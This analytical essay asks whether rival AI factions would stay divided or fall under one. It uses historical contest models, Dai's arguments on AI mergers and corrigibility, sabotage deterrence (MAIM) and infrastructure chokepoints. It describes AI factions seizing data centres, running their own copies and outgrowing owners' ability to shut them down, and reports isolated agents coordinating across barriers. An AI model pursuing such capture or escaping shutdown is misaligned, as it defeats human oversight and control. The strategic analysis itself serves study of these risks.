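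## Whether rival AI systems would stay divided or fall under one

One AI faction would end up in control only if winners kept what they took and losers did not recover, so breaking into a rival's system once would not be enough. Many European rulers won wars after 500 CE without rebuilding Rome, because they gained too little to overpower the next opponent and their victims often recovered. No AI factions have fought, so the arguments on both sides rest on models, historical comparison and short essays about systems that nobody has built.

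### What the winner keeps

Unlike human conquerors, a faction that took over a data centre would have no population to govern. It could load its own weights and start running its own copies that day, if the chips suited its software and the power stayed on. This is an inference from how the machines work, and nobody has measured how much captured compute a faction could use.

A faction's chance of conquering all the others would depend heavily on how much of what it captures it can use. Suppose eight factions have equal resources and one fights the other seven in turn, with the contest function's odds for flat land. If it can use none of what it captures, it has a 0.8 percent chance of winning all seven fights. If it can use half, the chance rises to 6.7 percent, and if it can use everything, to 12.5 percent.

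These figures assume that the winner keeps the machines. A faction that breaks into a computer over a network controls it only until the owner notices, disconnects it and wipes it. If the faction hijacks 100 machines a week and owners recover half of all hijacked machines each week, its holdings level off at about 200. Such recoveries would limit a faction's growth much as secession does in the fractured-land simulation. To keep the machines for good, a faction would also need to control the buildings and the electricity, which states and firms own.

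Owners' control over their AI systems may weaken. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that humans have leverage over AI because it depends on things they supply and because they can penalize it if bargaining fails, but that this leverage becomes insufficient as AI grows more capable. An AI faction that could run its own power plants and repair its own machines would no longer need anyone's permission to operate. Until then, owners can undo many conquests of one AI system by another by shutting down the machines involved.

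### Size without a bureaucracy

Empires and companies both get harder to run as they grow. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2019) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of human work, could remove much of this problem. Larger companies can spread their fixed costs, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people, so companies tend to stop growing at some size. Dai attributes many of these coordination costs to differences in values. Employees pursue their own interests, managers have to monitor them, and departments hide information from each other. If all the workers were copies of one AI with the same goals, nearly all of those costs would disappear.

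Suppose each worker in a firm of n people produces n^0.1 units and loses 0.001n units to monitoring and internal politics. Output per worker peaks at 1.50 when the firm has about 170 people. At 1,000 people it is 0.995, slightly less than one person would produce alone. Without those losses, the firm of 1,000 would produce 2.0 units per worker and would have no reason to stop growing.

Dai thinks some countries may foresee this, nationalise all their productive resources and put them under a single AGI. They could then out-compete countries that refused, unless those had some other advantage. Chinese emperors rotated their officials and still sometimes lost control of them. A ruler whose governors were loyal copies would not have this problem. In the fractured-land simulation, such governors would remove secession, which may be what keeps Europe divided there.

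Dai offers this argument only as a possibility, in a short post without a formal model. Copies might stop sharing goals once they learned different things or a rival tampered with some of them. They would also share weaknesses, so an attack that worked on one might work on all. And if every faction could grow without limit, economies of scale would favour the largest, but that would not mean it could defeat the rest.

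### Merging instead of fighting

Factions might also unite by agreement. In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of this work but makes it harder to get managers to act in the owners' interest. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because they could create a third AI that pursued a combination of their goals.

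He returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). Suppose two factions share 100 units of resources, and the stronger has an 80 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 units. The stronger faction can expect 64 units from fighting and the weaker one 16. A merged system that gave their goals weights of 80 and 20 would be better for both.

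European kings could have made similar bargains but usually didn't. Hoffman argues that this was because they could not divide glory. AI factions might not face that obstacle, but they would still have to agree on who would win a war and trust the merged system to honour the terms. Merging may also be gradual. Factions that can verify a few of each other's promises could form tighter alliances long before they merged, and use them to balance against the strongest faction instead of joining it.

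Human control might prevent mergers too. Dai points out that a corrigible AI, one that people can shut down or change, seemingly could not merge with an AI that was not corrigible in the same way. If he is right, a government or company that insists on controlling its own systems also prevents them from merging with rival systems. Dai concludes that corrigible AIs would be less competitive, because the ability to coordinate is probably an important part of competitiveness.

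### A lead that compounds

If AI systems do much of the research on their successors, the leader's advantage could grow by itself. *The Polarity Problem* starts from the natural idea that one system will dominate if it gains power quickly compared with the delay before a second such system appears. The paper criticises this idea as too vague because it does not specify how many factors matter or how they determine the probability of dominance.

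Hoffman's model can be used for a rough calculation. In the earlier example, the weaker side stopped competing once its costs were about 2.2 times the leader's. If the two sides started with equal costs and the leader's relative advantage compounded for seven weeks, it would have to grow by about 12 percent a week to pass that limit. Over four months, a little under 5 percent a week would be enough. A leader can therefore end the rivalry with slower growth if its rivals take longer to copy its advances.

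Epoch AI found that the lead among models has changed hands about every seven weeks, which suggests that no developer has yet had a compounding advantage of this size. But the figure covers only models that outsiders could compare. A developer could use a stronger model for its own research for months before releasing it, and the published rankings would not show that advantage.

### When heavier spending helps the defender

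In the contest functions used so far, doubling both sides' resources leaves the odds unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that in some kinds of conflict the total amount of resources also affects the odds. Their simplest illustration is a border wall. A wall that covers half the border does little, because attackers go around it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as effective. In 1940 Germany invaded France by a route that the Maginot Line did not cover.

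Their model of a ground invasion has the same pattern. Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops, and attackers need twice the defenders' numbers at a point to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has 2.5 units, the attacker concentrates its troops and gets one unit through. If each side has 5 units, none get through.

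They apply the idea to "zero days", software flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not. Suppose a system has N flaws, and attacker and defender search with efforts A and D, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker finds is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share the defender has missed.

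| Defender's effort, with 100 flaws in the system | Zero days for an equal attacker | Zero days for an attacker with four times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 19 |
| 25 | 18.75 | 75 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

More investment in searching for flaws helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When both search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can exploit those the defender missed. With enough searching, the defender finds nearly all of them and leaves the attacker few to exploit. In the last rows of the table, where investment is high, a faction with four times its rival's resources does hardly better than one with equal resources. If AI makes searching cheap enough, small factions might be able to defend themselves against large ones.

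This pattern occurs if four conditions hold: a defender can hold any point it fully covers, it has the resources to cover every point, attackers benefit from gaps until it does, and their overall success depends on breaking through somewhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because large numbers of interceptors would get in each other's way. In that case, adding missiles on both sides would always favour the attacker. A faction that could defend its software might therefore still lose its data centres to missiles.

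The software model also has weaknesses, because it assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that no new flaws appear. The paper found that defenders benefit if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and AI search tools might well cause this. New code hurts defenders, who have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous and expect defence to win clearly only if tools become that fast.

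Counting flaws may also understate the danger, because one can be enough to take over a system. In the fourth row of the table, the defender has found 90 percent of the flaws but still leaves nine for an equal attacker. The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but the GLM-5.3 experiment on Firefox showed that an AI can turn a published repair into an attack before users install the repair. A faction would have to repair its own machines as quickly as it found their flaws.

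### Sabotage as a way to keep rivals level

A faction too weak to defeat the leader might still be able to slow it down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on this idea. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect states to see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to their survival. The United States and China would each threaten to sabotage any such project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical attacks.

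*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a standoff in which each side threatens to sabotage the other's AI development may emerge by default, and lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme among the precedents. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see the other's progress well enough and was capable enough of sabotaging it.

Critics doubt both conditions. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that AI research is automated in small steps, so no single step clearly crosses a line. Developers cannot predict how well their next model will find software flaws, and a foreign government knows less than they do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) agrees that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual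 sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

MIRI also argues that sabotage only delays a project. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a sabotaged model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly.

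That is a serious objection to a plan for preventing superintelligence. But a delay may be enough to keep factions divided if it falls mainly on the leader. In Hoffman's example, a ruler with costs of 3 gave up against a rival with costs of 1. If sabotage raised the leader's costs to 1.5, the prize needed for a contest would fall from 160 to 90, below the actual prize of 100, and the weaker side would keep competing. If each side raised the other's costs by half, the ratio of their costs would still be 3 and the weaker side would still give up. The tabletop results do not show which case applies, because MIRI does not report which side lost more time.

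*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, defends threats of sabotage with an argument close to the theory of balancing. RAND researchers had called such threats unilateral and coercive. The article replies that a bid for total power is itself coercive, and that sabotage helps maintain some balance. It also expects norms to adapt, since mutual assured destruction once seemed absurd too. This defence works best if the states involved are already close in strength.

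### Surviving the first blow

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works out how large a prize would have to be before a first strike was worth attempting:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

A first strike is worth less the harder it is to disarm the rival. Suppose the attacker loses 10 units by striking and another 100 if the rival retaliates. If the strike has a 90% chance of disarming the rival before it can retaliate, the prize has to be worth more than about 22 units to justify the attempt. If the chance is 10%, the prize has to be worth more than 1,000.

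The paper argues that a race to AGI has no equivalent of retaliation, because a country that built a controllable AGI would dominate all others in every field. This assumes the leader can turn better AI into control of everything else before anyone can respond. The assumption is less plausible if rivals have independent data centres and power supplies.

Frelinger and Mueller of RAND, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), advise the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If several powers could survive a first attack, an early lead would be less likely to become permanent.

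*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if leading AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. So although resilience can help a follower survive and catch up, a leader's resilience may leave its rivals with no way to slow it down except war.

### Cables, grids and whoever controls them

History helps least with shared infrastructure. Rival factions may use the same power grid, undersea cables and chip plants. Mountains between two kingdoms hindered both armies, but a shared cable carries both sides' traffic, and either side might cut it or take it over.

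Threatening to destroy something both sides need can discourage an attack, but only while both need it. Suppose two factions draw on one grid. If either cuts the power, both stop. If one of them builds its own generators, it can cut the grid with little harm to itself, and its threat becomes much more credible than its rival's. If the other side also built generators, the balance would return, because neither could then use the grid as a threat.

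The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that networks often concentrate traffic in a few hubs, giving the states that control those hubs lasting power over others. Such a state can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

Their main examples are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. According to Lawfare, the United States used SWIFT data after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to pursue organisations that funded terrorists. In 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks. Iran could not retaliate in kind because it controlled no comparable hub.

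Cloud companies could probably do both of these things to a faction that rented their machines. They can see some of its activity, such as when it uses computing power, and they can usually suspend its account. A faction that controlled a major cloud company would have this power over its customers, including rivals.

The Mediterranean is a better comparison than the Alps for the networks that several rivals now share. The sea helped keep states apart while several navies shared it, then helped hold an empire together once Rome controlled it. The networks could change in a similar way if one rival gained control of the main hubs.

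The comparison breaks down in one way that favours division. Carthage could sink Roman ships but could not destroy the sea, whereas a losing AI faction might be able to damage cables or power stations and deny them to the winner. RAND researchers note that AI incidents could spread through infrastructure and supply chains, and that even modest advantages in resilience could let firms or nations that lost the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later. A hegemon that depended on one grid would have good reason to fear such damage, including from people who belonged to no faction.

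### A star or a web

The economist Hilton Root explains the contrast between China and Europe by the shape of their networks. He describes imperial China as a hub with spokes, in which communications flowed outward from the centre, and Europe's royal houses as a denser web formed through marriage, according to New Books Network's *Networking History*. Root argues that both were "small worlds", in which a few steps connect any member to any other, and that they differed in how their connections were arranged.

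According to LSE's *Book Review* (2020), Root's *Network Origins of the Global Economy* describes a trade-off between stability and resilience. Disturbances were rare in China's network, but when one did occur, it brought down the whole system, and a very similar system then replaced it. Europe's network was disturbed more often and recovered better. Root's *Network Structure and Economic Change* (2020) credits Europe's network with advantages in innovation and in resistance to collapse.

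A network's shape affects whether losing one place disconnects the rest. If ten provinces connect only to one capital, losing the capital cuts all ten off from each other. If eleven towns form a ring, each connected to its two neighbours, losing any one leaves the other ten connected. In the first network, an accident that strikes one place at random has a 1-in-11 chance of hitting the capital, but an enemy will aim for it.

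Root's argument is partly circular as an explanation of why China unified, since a single state with a capital already looks like a hub with spokes. Marriage ties also do not reliably keep kingdoms apart, and Charles V, for example, inherited much of his empire through them. The argument is more useful for explaining why Chinese dynasties fell completely and similar ones followed. One reason may be that whoever captured the centre also gained the connections built to serve it.

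AI networks could work the same way. If most compute ran under one company's control software, a faction that took over that software might gain control of everything connected to it, and a second faction could later do the same to the first. The system would have one ruler at a time, but no ruler would be secure. Independently run data centres would suffer more local break-ins but would be much harder to take over as a whole.

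### What happened in 2026

Recent tests are relevant to several of these arguments, though none involved factions at war. In August, METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents at OpenAI had communicated and acted together, which supports the view that agents can coordinate across software barriers. These agents all worked for one developer, so the report is not evidence about whether agents built by rival companies would cooperate or fight.

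The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests measure how well an AI system attacks. A war between factions would also depend on how fast each side repaired its machines, and on whether an attacker could hold what it took while the defender used similarly capable AI to take it back. The tests cannot show whether attackers or defenders will benefit first as flaws become easier to find.

Epoch's seven-week figure has a similar limit. It shows that leads have been short among commercial developers that buy chips, publish some results and sell access to customers. A faction that meant to subdue the others would have reasons to hide its best model and stop trading with them, and public rankings might then no longer show who was ahead.
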